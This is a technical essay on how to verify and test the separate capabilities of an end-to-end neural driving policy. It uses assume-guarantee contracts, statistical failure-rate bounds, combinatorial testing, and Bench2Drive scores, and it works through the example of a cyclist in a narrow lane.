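The theory describes a component as the set of behaviours it allows. For a car, a behaviour is a complete record of one drive: the road, the weather, everyone else's movements, and the car's own position and commands at every moment. An end-to-end policy is the set M of all drives in which the car's commands are always the ones the network would compute from its sensor data. When two components run together, a drive can happen only if both allow it, so the combined system is the intersection of their sets.

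A contract C = (A, G) is a pair of sets of drives. The assumption A contains the drives in which the component's surroundings are as the engineers expect, and the guarantee G contains those in which the component does its job. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) defines an implementation of C as a component that meets G in every environment that meets A. If M is the set of drives possible with that component, this means M ∩ A ⊆ G. For example, if a lane-keeping contract assumes visible markings and guarantees that the car stays between them, a network that does so satisfies the contract even if it wanders on unmarked roads.

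Saturating a contract writes this exemption into the guarantee by replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of drives outside A. The saturated lane guarantee contains every drive in which the car stays between the lines or the markings are not visible. The same components satisfy the contract as before, but the check simplifies to M ⊆ G. All the contracts below are saturated.

A contract C′ = (A′, G′) refines C = (A, G) if A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G. This means that C′ accepts every environment that C accepts and permits no behaviour that C rules out. Any component that satisfies C′ also satisfies C. For example, a lane-keeping contract that covers both rain and dry weather refines one that covers only dry weather.

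### Composition and conjunction

Composition joins the contracts of different components. Suppose a lane camera assumes visible markings and guarantees an estimate of the car's position that is accurate to 0.1 m. A steering controller assumes an estimate that accurate and guarantees that the car stays in its lane. Their composition is

C₁ ⊗ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂).

The combined system has both guarantees and needs only visible markings, because the camera supplies what the controller assumes. The term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) produces this effect by adding back the drives that a working camera and controller would never produce, such as one with clear markings and an estimate 0.5 m off. The environment therefore doesn't have to rule them out. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) extends the formula to any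 finite number of components and describes the result as the strongest contract that the system satisfies when each component meets its own.

Conjunction joins several requirements on one component. It dates from early in the theory: Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *Un modele générique de contrat*, already described a single component by a set of contracts, each for a different aspect of its behaviour. The formula is

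C₁ ∧ C₂ = (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂).

*Pacti* (2023) explains the formula as requiring each guarantee to hold whenever its own assumption holds. This reading depends on saturation. Suppose the second contract assumes daylight and guarantees cyclists 1.5 m of space. Without saturation, the formula would also require 1.5 m in the dark whenever the lane markings were visible.

The two formulas have the same guarantee but different assumptions. Components in a composition can satisfy each other's assumptions, but when all the requirements apply to one component, the environment has to satisfy every assumption.

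Incer and colleagues also define merging, which requires both guarantees only in drives where both assumptions hold. Any component that satisfies the conjunction also satisfies the merger. So if a network provably meets the lane and cyclist contracts, it meets both guarantees on a marked road with a cyclist in daylight, and that case needs no separate proof.

A complete car needs composition as well as conjunction, because the network works with brakes and steering hardware that have their own contracts. *Contract Theories*, a set of lecture slides by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), states that the order of these operations matters. Conjoining all the requirements on each component and then composing the components gives a contract at least as strong as composing the components for each requirement separately and then conjoining the results.

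### Several contracts on one network

The capabilities of an end-to-end policy are several requirements on one component, so they call for conjunction. Suppose a team has proved that a fixed network satisfies n contracts:

M ⊆ G₁, M ⊆ G₂, …, M ⊆ Gₙ.

If M ⊆ Gᵢ for every i, then M ⊆ G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ, so the network satisfies all n guarantees together. The converse also holds, so proving the guarantees separately is equivalent to proving them jointly.

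This argument holds even when capabilities share weights, because any interaction that breaks a guarantee must make at least one of the separate proofs fail. A lane-keeping proof has to cover every drive in A₁. If A₁ requires only visible markings, it includes drives with a cyclist at the roadside, a bus pulling out, or both. If the sight of a cyclist disturbed the network's steering enough to take the vehicle out of its lane, the proof would fail. Under ISO 26262, two capabilities in the same weights can't count as independent or free from interference, but the argument doesn't require them to be.

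The result therefore justifies separate validation only for contracts with broad assumptions. A lane-keeping test on an empty road is evidence for a much weaker contract, which assumes visible markings and nobody else on the road. Most tests that carmakers run on one function at a time also provide evidence for such weaker contracts.

The theory also clarifies the side claim W. Let D be the drives within the car's operational design domain, and S the safe drives. The separate contracts add up to a safe car if their conjunction refines the contract (D, S ∪ ¬D), which means

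D ⊆ A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ and G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ ⊆ S ∪ ¬D.

Neither condition refers to the network. The half of W about capabilities working together follows from the proofs, and the other half concerns the list of requirements, which engineers can examine before they train anything.

### Gaps between assumptions

Suppose a team turns the three easy tests from the cyclist example into three contracts. One assumes an empty road, one a wide road, and one a route without cyclists. A cyclist in a narrow lane violates all three assumptions. A network could satisfy every contract and still drive into that cyclist, because a saturated guarantee permits anything when its assumption fails.

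Such a drive violates both refinement conditions. No assumption covers it, and every saturated guarantee includes it even though it is unsafe. Finding it requires a description of D and S complete enough to include it, so Salay and Czarnecki's objection about missing specifications applies here too. Contract theory can show that a list of capabilities fails to cover a given model of the road, but not that the model includes everything the car will meet.

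The joint assumption can also be misleading. Benveniste and colleagues point out in the 2015 slides that when two contracts share no variables, the usual way of extending them to a common set of variables makes A₁ ∪ A₂ always true, so every environment counts as acceptable. An engineer who read the joint assumption as a list of covered conditions would conclude that the contracts covered everything, so the assumptions need to be checked one by one.

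### The cyclist in the narrow lane

A team that closes the gap by broadening the assumptions may find that the guarantees conflict, as they do in the 3.5 m lane. With its mirrors, the car from that example is about 2.2 m wide. Let the cyclist take up the 0.7 m nearest the kerb, and let x be the distance from the kerb to the near side of the car as it passes. Then:

- staying in the lane requires x + 2.2 ≤ 3.5, so x ≤ 1.3;
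- leaving a 1.5 m gap requires x − 0.7 ≥ 1.5, so x ≥ 2.2.

No position satisfies both. The car needs 0.7 + 1.5 + 2.2 = 4.4 m and is short by 0.9 m. It could still meet both demands by not passing at all, so the conflict is complete only when progress counts too. Suppose the car has to be past the cyclist within 30 seconds, the cyclist rides at 20 km/h, and the lane stays narrow for 500 m, which takes the cyclist 90 seconds. The car then has three options:

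| What the car does | Stays in lane | Leaves 1.5 m | Passes within 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cyclist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Passes 0.9 m over the line | No | Yes | Yes |
| Passes within the lane, 0.6 m from the cyclist | Yes | No | Yes |

Any two of the demands can be met together, but not all three, so an engineer who reviewed the requirements in pairs would find no conflict. The conflict also depends on the length of the narrow stretch. If the lane widened after 100 m, the cyclist would reach the wider section in 18 seconds, and the car could wait and still pass in time.

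Contract theory treats this as a problem of consistency, where a contract is consistent if at least one component can satisfy it. *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (2021) defines the conjunction of two contracts as the largest contract that refines both, and notes that a contract refining both always exists, though it may have no implementations. A component that allowed no drives would satisfy any contract, since the empty set is a subset of every set. Benveniste and colleagues therefore specify that components cannot constrain their environment, so a driving policy may not meet its requirements by excluding cyclists from the environment.

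Inconsistent contracts can't lead to a false proof, because no network could satisfy all three across the narrow lane, so at least one proof would fail. A network can pass all three tests only because they leave that lane out. If the team keeps the assumptions narrow, the contracts don't cover the lane, and if it widens them to include it, the contracts conflict. Either way, somebody has to decide what the car should do there.

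One reasonable decision is to allow no exceptions to the gap requirement. The lane contract then lets the car cross the line to pass a cyclist if the markings permit it and the oncoming lane is clear for long enough. If the car drives at 50 km/h and starts 15 m behind the cyclist, it gains 8.3 m every second and is 15 m ahead after 3.6 seconds. In that time, the car and an oncoming car at the same speed each cover 50 m, so the oncoming lane has to be clear for at least 100 m, plus a margin. The progress contract now assumes that such an opening arises in time. A car that waits behind the cyclist and passes when the road is clear satisfies all three revised contracts, which proves that they are consistent in this situation.

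After the revision, the lane-keeping contract refers to cyclists, oncoming traffic and the type of line, so a test on an empty road with clear markings no longer covers all of it. The team can still check one contract at a time, but it had to consider all three together when writing them.

### When tests replace proofs

M ⊆ G is a statement about every drive the network allows, but a test programme samples only a few of them. In the slides, Benveniste and colleagues define an observer as a test that returns true or false. A false result means that the component does not satisfy the contract, but a true result does not prove that it does. An observer for a conjunction can run the separate tests and return true only if they all do.

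The lane-keeping team and the cyclist team can therefore pool their failures without loss, since a failure of either contract is a failure of the conjunction. Pooling their passes shows only that no test has found a failure yet. To prove a contract, engineers need a different technique, abstraction, which means replacing the system with a simpler model and proving the property on that model. Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger (2014) found that abstraction can be done entirely piece by piece for conjunction but only partly for composition.

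Shared weights matter again when a capability is tested on samples instead of proved, because an interaction between the two capabilities could occur only in drives that nobody sampled. A proof of lane keeping covers drives with cyclists even if nobody thought of them, but a sample of empty roads includes no such drives. How much confidence a given number of passes justifies is a statistical question.

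### Proofs about systems that contain neural networks

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, proposed contracts for cars that use a neural network as a component. Their example is an emergency-braking system with a network that classifies traffic lights. The car must stop within three seconds whenever the light is red. One contract covers the braking system and the vehicle, and guarantees that the speed reaches zero within three seconds if the classifier outputs "red". The other requires the network to label red lights as red. Together the contracts imply that the car meets the stopping requirement, so the proof splits the system by component.

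The network's contract is the difficult part. Păsăreanu and colleagues grouped inputs with known labels into clusters and used a solver to check whether the network gave the same label to every point in the region around each cluster. They had no results for traffic lights but reported some for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that uses 45 small networks with five inputs each. They started from 2,662,704 inputs and proved 177 regions safe, 125 against any wrong advisory and 52 against particular wrong ones. In one region, the network gives the advisory "clear of conflict" for every input within 0.28 of a central point, on normalised scales.

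Each of these regional results is a requirement on a network's output for part of its input space, so they combine by conjunction. However, they divide the inputs of a single capability rather than separating one capability from another. The guarantees also hold only inside the regions, so Păsăreanu and colleagues propose monitoring for inputs that fall in the gaps. The gaps would be far larger for a camera, because a colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million input values instead of five.

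A later study, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023), avoids analysing the network. It considers an aircraft that steers using a camera and a perception network, with the required property that the aircraft stays on the taxiway. The researchers modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite set of states and transitions, and first checked that the aircraft would stay on the taxiway with perfect perception. They then worked backwards from the states that violate the property to find every sequence of perception outputs that could lead to one. Ruling out those sequences gives the weakest assumption about perception that keeps the aircraft on the taxiway, so a perception component that violates it could let the aircraft leave.

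The assumptions they generated were small enough for people to read. But they called it "infeasible" to prove that the network satisfies one, because the network is complex and the camera and its surroundings are hard to model. Instead, they use the assumption to monitor the network's outputs during operation. This proof also divides the system into components, and it depends on an interface between perception and control that an end-to-end policy lacks. If the method were applied to such a policy, the only conventional part left would be the vehicle's motion, and the weakest assumption would describe every sequence of steering and braking commands that keeps the car safe.

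### Separate controllers for parts of a task

In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues come closer to dividing a driving task by capability. Their system is a simulated model racing car that must not touch the walls of a corridor 1.5 m wide. It drives at up to 2.4 m/s and steers ten times a second, using distances measured by a laser scanner. They divided every track into five types of segment: straights, left and right turns of 90 degrees, and sharper left and right turns of 120 degrees. They trained a separate small network to drive each type, and another network, the mode predictor, to recognise which type came next.

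For each segment type, Ivanov and colleagues defined a pre-region, a set of positions, angles and speeds in which the car may enter, and a post-region in which it must leave. They then had to prove that the car reaches the post-region from anywhere in the pre-region without touching a wall, and that every state in a post-region leads into the pre-region of whichever segment follows. If both hold, the car can safely complete a track of any length built from the five types. They obtained such a proof for a learned controller after three or four attempts with different training rewards. They also found it much harder to train a single network for a whole track.

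Here the proof divides a task into stages, with a different network for each. The car drives only one type of segment at a time, such as a sharp left turn or a straight, whereas it may have to keep its lane and make room for a cyclist at the same time. The stages are still not fully separate, because the mode predictor can be wrong, for instance when a corner is beyond the scanner's range and the track looks straight. The proof for one segment type therefore has to allow for the networks trained for the others.

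The scale is also much smaller than a road car's. Ivanov and colleagues used 21 laser rays instead of the 1,081 in a full scan, because the difficulty of verification grows exponentially with the number of rays.

Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, dealt with two functions that do operate together, adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. Neither can guarantee safety alone. Lane keeping can't hold the car in a bend at any speed, and cruise control can't limit the sideways forces without some assumption about how sharply the car turns. The link between them is the highest speed at which the tyres still grip,

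v ≤ √(gμ/κ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, μ the friction between tyres and road, and κ the curvature of the car's path. In a bend with a radius of 50 m, a friction coefficient of 0.7 gives a limit of about 67 km/h, and 0.4, as on a wet road, gives about 50 km/h. This condition was missing from the initial specification, and Nenchev and colleagues added it when they wrote the contracts. Cruise control now assumes that lane keeping holds the curvature within bounds, and lane keeping assumes that cruise control does the same for the speed.

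For each function, they computed an invariant set, a set of states from which at least one permitted command keeps the car inside the set at the next step. A verifier then checked that the controller always chooses such a command. Checking one step ahead is enough because the car is still in the set at the next step, where the same argument applies. They proved that if both controllers pass separately, the combined system stays within its limits. They verified seven types of controller, conventional and neural, in minutes.

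This proof divides the system by component, with separate controllers for cruise control and lane keeping. Both contracts could in principle apply to a single network that outputs acceleration and curvature, but the verifier would then have to cover every combination of distance, speed, lane position and heading that the network receives. The study also assumes perfect perception, so its controllers receive exact distances and angles, whereas an end-to-end policy receives images.

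### Interfaces that lose meaning

The most recent of these works, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), is a research agenda without experiments. Zheng and colleagues recommend dividing a system into components with explicit interfaces and concentrating proofs on the parts that engineers can specify, instead of trying to prove a large model correct. They warn that contracts are insufficient if the interfaces don't preserve the meaning of what passes through them. For example, a mistranslation of a network's output into "the cyclist is 1.5 m away" can have the required format and still invalidate all later reasoning.

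In the narrow-lane example, suppose the perception component measures the distance to the cyclist from the middle of the car, but the planner treats it as the distance from the car's side. Both use metres, and each may satisfy its own contract as its team understands it. But the car's side is 1.1 m from its middle, so when the planner keeps the reported distance at 1.5 m, the real gap is 0.4 m.

Zheng and colleagues divide a system into components, and an end-to-end policy has fewer interfaces where such an error could occur. But its contracts still use words like "cyclist" and "gap", while the network receives only sensor data. To prove a contract about cyclists, engineers need a mathematical description of which images contain one, and that description can introduce the same loss of meaning. None of these studies proves several capabilities of a single network that must exercise them at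 the same time. The logic for combining such proofs is simple, but the obstacle is obtaining even one for a network that drives from camera images.

### After the weights change

A proof of M ⊆ G applies to one set of drives, M. Retraining replaces M with a new set, M′, so the proof no longer applies.

Composition gives engineers some protection from this. If a supplier replaces a component with another that satisfies the same contract, the proofs for the other components remain valid. Zheng and colleagues likewise conclude that updating a learned component does not require verifying the whole system again, provided that the new version meets the same contracts and its interfaces still preserve meaning. In an end-to-end car, the proofs for the brakes and steering hardware would remain valid after such an update, but engineers would have to verify the network against all of its contracts again.

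How many of the racing car's proofs survive retraining depends on its design. If the car always identified its segment correctly, retraining the network for sharp right turns would leave the other four proofs intact. With a mode predictor that can be wrong, the retrained network might take control in another type of segment, so the team would have to check those proofs too. An end-to-end policy has no separate network for sharp right turns, so a team that retrains it has to prove all the contracts again. The team can still reuse its work on the contracts themselves, because the gap in the original assumptions and the conflict in the 3.5 m lane come from the requirements, not the weights.

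## How much evidence separate tests supply

When engineers can't prove that a network meets a guarantee, they have to rely on tests. They can use the number of passed tests to calculate a statistical upper limit on how often the system fails. They can use the same arithmetic to show why they would like to test a driving system in pieces, and how much they could miss by doing so.

### From passes to a failure rate

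Suppose a car fails to yield in a fraction p of its encounters with crossing cyclists. If testers observe n independent encounters, the probability that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with n passes, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 300 encounters without a failure, the testers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the car fails in at most 1 per cent of such encounters. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 475 encounters to make the same claim.

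A 95 per cent confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains. It is not the probability that the system's failure rate is below the limit.

Even if a car passes all twelve bicycle runs in UN Regulation 152, the exact binomial 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 22 per cent. The runs also aren't a random sample of encounters with cyclists, since they all stage the same crossing.

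A thousand simulator runs at one junction may provide far less evidence than a thousand independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that in some cases a record without failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few, because a long run of passes can be a sign that the trials resemble each other.

### The mileage for a whole car

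Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to complete vehicles. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. They also calculated the mileage for harder claims and for less severe outcomes:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
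|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', after driving with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. With 10,000 cars, the times fall to about six and a half weeks and five years. The software has to stay the same throughout each test, so a company that retrains its network every month could not finish either one, even with 10,000 cars.

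Zhao and colleagues object that the calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it reaches the road, such as evidence that a simple emergency-stop system works. Their method includes this knowledge, but they concede that some reliability targets remain too high to verify in practice. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* still cites the 11 billion miles in its 2025 discussion of test coverage to help explain why most research concentrates on critical scenarios.

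Testing one capability at a time avoids much of this driving. Deaths are rare partly because several things usually have to go wrong together, whereas a failure to yield is more common and can be seen even when nobody is hurt. Testers can also stage encounters with cyclists instead of waiting for them to happen.

### Adding up separate failure rates

Separate failure rates can support a claim about the whole car through a simple inequality, the union bound. If Fᵢ is the event that guarantee i fails, then

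P(F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ).

Adding the failure rates of the separate guarantees never understates how often at least one fails, because a drive in which two fail is counted twice. This holds even if the failures aren't independent or the capabilities share weights. For example, if a car has ten guarantees and each fails once per 100,000 km, the car breaks one or more of them at most once per 10,000 km. If all ten always failed together, the rate would be only once per 100,000 km.

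The inequality requires each rate to describe the full range of real driving. A team could meet this requirement by scoring all ten guarantees on the same road drives, but then it gains nothing by dividing the validation into ten parts. After 300,000 km with no failure of any kind, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one failure per 100,000 km for the whole car, a tenth of the sum of the ten separate limits.

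Separate tests save distance by leaving out driving that doesn't use the capability. Suppose a car meets a crossing cyclist once every 20 km and fails to yield in one encounter out of 5,000, or once per 100,000 km. To demonstrate that rate, a team needs 15,000 encounters without a failure. These would take 300,000 km on the road, but a simulator could run them without the driving in between. The simulated test is valid if the simulator is accurate and the staged encounters have the same mix of weather, traffic and road layouts as real ones.

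Combining ten limits also weakens confidence in the total. Each limit at 95 per cent confidence has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the union bound guarantees only 50 per cent confidence that all ten are right. For 95 per cent confidence overall, each limit needs 99.5 per cent confidence. This replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 5.3 and raises the number of encounters needed from 15,000 to about 26,500.

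### When the easy encounters stand in for all of them

Tests of an isolated capability usually leave out the encounters in which the car has to do something else as well. Suppose yielding fails in 0.1 per cent of simple encounters and in 5 per cent of combined ones, where the car must also deal with, say, a narrow lane and oncoming traffic. If 2 per cent of real encounters are combined, the overall failure rate is

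0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% = 0.198%.

The overall failure rate is about double the 0.1 per cent found in the isolated test, because half of all failures occur in the 2 per cent of encounters that the test omits. More simple trials would only measure the 0.1 per cent more precisely.

A stratified estimate deals with this by testing each kind of encounter separately and weighting the results by how often each kind occurs. Suppose a team has run 3,000 simple trials without a failure and no combined trials. By the rule of three, the simple failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent, but the combined failure rate could be anything up to 100 per cent, so the overall limit is about 2.1 per cent. Adding 60 combined trials without a failure lowers the overall limit to about 0.2 per cent. The limits on the simple and combined rates then hold together with at least 90 per cent confidence. A car that failed in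 5 per cent of combined encounters would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 60 trials.

A few well-chosen trials can therefore supply more evidence than thousands of others, but the team has to know which encounters count as combined and how common they are. In a city where 10 per cent of encounters are combined, the same car would fail in 0.59 per cent of all encounters, three times as often as before. To calculate an overall rate from a list of pass rates by scenario, such as Tesla's (examined in a later section), a team needs to know how common each scenario is.

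### Counting the combinations

With ten capabilities there are many kinds of combined encounter. The table gives 300 trials to each combination, enough to limit its failure rate to 1 per cent if nothing fails:

| What the team tests | Number | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Single capabilities | 10 | 3,000 |
| Pairs | 45 | 13,500 |
| Triples | 120 | 36,000 |
| Every non-empty subset | 1,023 | 306,900 |

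Software testers have a way to reduce such numbers. A covering array is a list of test runs in which every combination of values for any t factors appears at least once. The following four runs cover all pairs of values for three yes-or-no factors, which have eight possible combinations:

| Run | Cyclist ahead | Narrow lane | Oncoming car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
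| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, but six runs cover every pair. However, the four runs above never combine a cyclist, a narrow lane and an oncoming car. In that scene, the car being tested can neither pass the cyclist within its lane nor cross the line. An array that covers all triples would include that scene.

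For conventional software, there are some data on whether testing pairs is enough. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) compared several collections of fault reports. One covered 15 years of American medical device recalls. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected the faults behind 97 per cent of the 109 recalls with enough detail to analyse, and the most complex fault needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of documented failures, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective on planning software for a NASA spacecraft, where it detected over 80 per cent of some kinds of bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

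The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked, calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing all four-way to six-way combinations, but acknowledges that this can't guarantee finding every defect. Kuhn and colleagues attached two conditions that driving violates. The factors should have a small set of discrete values, and the software's behaviour should not depend on complex sequences of events. Engineers can divide a continuous quantity such as a cyclist's speed into ranges, but they then assume that the car behaves the same way throughout each range.

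A covering array also tests some combinations only once. One test is enough to find a bug that appears whenever its conditions hold, but if a network fails in 5 per cent of scenes with a given combination, a single run will miss the problem 95 per cent of the time. A team could run each of the six rows 300 times with different details, for 1,800 trials in all, so that every pair of values gets at least 300 trials. But five of the six rows would combine six of the ten demands in one scene, which may seldom happen on real roads, and a failure wouldn't show which of the six was responsible.

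### Whether neural networks fit the pattern

NIST also applies the interaction rule to self-driving cars. Its page *Autonomous Systems* describes a fatal crash in Tesla's Autopilot mode as a combination of four factors: a white truck, a bright sky, and the truck's height and angle. It also cites a 2023 comparison by Klück, Li and colleagues, in which three-way combinations exposed every type of fault they had listed for automated driving systems. Yet NIST says on the same page that assuring systems with neural networks is an unsolved problem.

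In an early study, *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2021) applied pairs of image changes to the inputs of two steering networks and counted how many artificial neurons became active. In most cases, the pairs activated more neurons than images from an existing tool did. This result provides little evidence about failures, and NIST itself doubts that neuron coverage has much to do with safety.

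A more direct test, of models that answer questions about photographs, came in November 2026. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) altered the images for 1,500 questions in 20 ways, with changes such as blur or compression at four strengths, and altered the wording in another 20 ways, for example with typing errors. It then tried all 400 combinations of one image change and one text change. In one case, slight blur and slightly garbled text each left a model's answer correct, but together they changed it from "black" to "brown".

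The two strongest models Wan and Wang tested were Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. Of the questions that passed all 40 single tests, 29 per cent failed under at least one combination of tests for Qwen2.5-VL, and 26 per cent did for Qwen3-VL. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed runs, about 90 per cent failed again, so chance explains little of this. The percentages depend on the number of attempts, since each question had 400 chances to fail and the models failed in under 0.6 per cent of those runs. The failures were also concentrated in certain questions. If Qwen2.5-VL's failures had been spread across the questions at random, about 87 per cent of the questions would have failed at least once, rather than 29 per cent.

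Wan and Wang also tested covering arrays. Their four factors were the kind and strength of each image change and the kind and strength of each text change. Covering every pair of values took 25 runs, which found only 53 per cent of the vulnerable questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 57 per cent for Qwen3-VL. Trying the strongest disturbances first found 65 and 68 per cent with the same number of runs, but some questions that survived every combination at full strength failed at a milder one. With only four factors, the study can't contradict a rule that allows up to six, but it shows that covering pairs, which worked well for medical devices, can miss nearly half of the vulnerable cases in a neural network.

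Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, had more success with pairs. They tested five networks, including one that detects objects in driving scenes and one that recognises traffic signs, under disturbances such as brightness and blur. If disturbances act independently, the scores multiply, so a network that scores 90, 80 and 70 per cent under three separate disturbances should score 50.4 per cent under all three. But disturbances often interact, so Arif and colleagues trained a small statistical model on the results for single disturbances and pairs, and used it to predict accuracy under three or four at once. The aggregate error was below 7 per cent, and the method needed 60 to 80 per cent fewer runs of the network.

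The two studies are compatible because Arif and colleagues predict the average accuracy over a whole set of images, while Wan and Wang follow individual questions. An average can be predictable even when individual failures are not. A prediction error of several percentage points is acceptable for finding the conditions that need more testing, but too large for estimating a failure rate of 0.1 per cent.

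Both studies vary the quality of the input, and neither tests several driving capabilities at once. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging whether a set of simulated drives is varied enough, gives credit for pairs of categories as well as single ones, on the grounds that failures often arise from interactions between context and behaviour. But its score records only whether a pair has occurred in the tests, and a single occurrence leaves the failure rate almost unknown.

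### Which old trials count after retraining

The rule of three assumes that all n trials test the same system. Interpreted strictly, it resets n to zero for every capability after retraining. But a safety argument has to stay valid over future releases (*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, 2025), and a company often can't repeat every trial after each update to its network.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) criticise the usual "all-or-nothing" choice between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it all. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts with a few beliefs that an assessor can defend. Of the probability distributions that fit those beliefs, it uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

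In their example, a car that has driven through a winter without failure now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 80 per cent confident that the car fails in at most one scenario out of 10,000 in each season, and 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor wants to show that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in this claim is 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 per cent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Each winter scenario therefore supplies roughly an eighth as much evidence as a summer one, and beyond a certain point, more winter scenarios add almost no confidence.

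The software is the same in both seasons, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. Zhao and colleagues used a similar approach in 2020 for a new version of a car, with separate but related failure rates before and after the change. The difficulty is justifying the belief that the new version is no worse. For the change of season, the assessor can point to fewer hazardous road conditions, which occur in 9 per cent of scenarios instead of 14. A team that has retrained its network on cyclist data may have good reason to expect better yielding, but the retraining is no reason to expect lane keeping to be as good as before. The team would need evidence for each capability, since researchers have measured regressions, covered in a later section, that make it risky to assume a capability is no worse.

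Past test failures may be easier to reuse than passes. Wan and Wang ranked their combinations by how often other models had failed on them, then tested each Qwen model in that order. The first 25 combinations found about 80 per cent of the vulnerable questions, and the first ten found about 70 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for the strongest disturbances. A ranking from other models worked almost as well as one from the model's own earlier results. Because the ranking only sets the order of testing, a wrong one wastes some trials but doesn't create false confidence that the new model is safe where the old one was.

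Whether a company can reuse test evidence depends on what it recorded. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a safety monitor that allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They found that when the records don't distinguish these failures, even an assessor who tries to use them cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. In their example, each decision is labelled with the software version and the conditions, such as version 5.2 at a junction with traffic lights, in daylight, on a dry road, at 10 to 15 m/s. These labels let a team decide after an update which trials are still relevant to which capability, which it couldn't do from a total of kilometres and crashes.

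## Experiments on abilities tested alone and together

Researchers have to measure how much more often a network fails when a situation makes several demands at once, because they can't calculate it from the network's design. For driving, the closest they have come to measuring it is in CARLA, a simulator where research groups have run the same end-to-end policies on short routes with one difficulty each and on long routes with many.

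### Short routes with one scenario each

*Bench2Drive* (Jia et al., 2024) has 220 CARLA routes of about 150 m, each with one staged scenario, such as a parked car that blocks the lane. The routes cover 44 kinds of scenario, with an average of five routes per kind. The test is closed-loop, and a policy passes a route only if it finishes without an infraction. The benchmark groups the scenarios into five abilities, and one scenario can count towards two of them.

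Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, collected the scores of 16 policies by ability. These are five of them, as percentages of routes passed:

| Policy | Merging | Overtaking | Emergency braking | Giving way | Traffic signs | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 14.1 | 17.8 | 21.7 | 10.0 | 14.2 | 16.4 |
| SimLingo | 53.8 | 67.4 | 81.7 | 50.0 | 77.2 | 67.3 |
| HiP-AD | 50.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 | 40.0 | 72.1 | 69.1 |
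| BevAD | 71.7 | 74.1 | 75.6 | 76.7 | 75.4 | 72.7 |
| BLUE | 61.4 | 80.0 | 93.3 | 50.0 | 84.7 | 76.2 |

The breakdown is useful because the overall score hides large differences. BLUE passes more routes than BevAD but is far worse at giving way. However, the giving-way group has only two kinds of scenario, with about ten routes in total, so one route changes the score by about ten points. Published tables also disagree about older policies. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists UniAD at 8.9 per cent for merging and 20 per cent for giving way.

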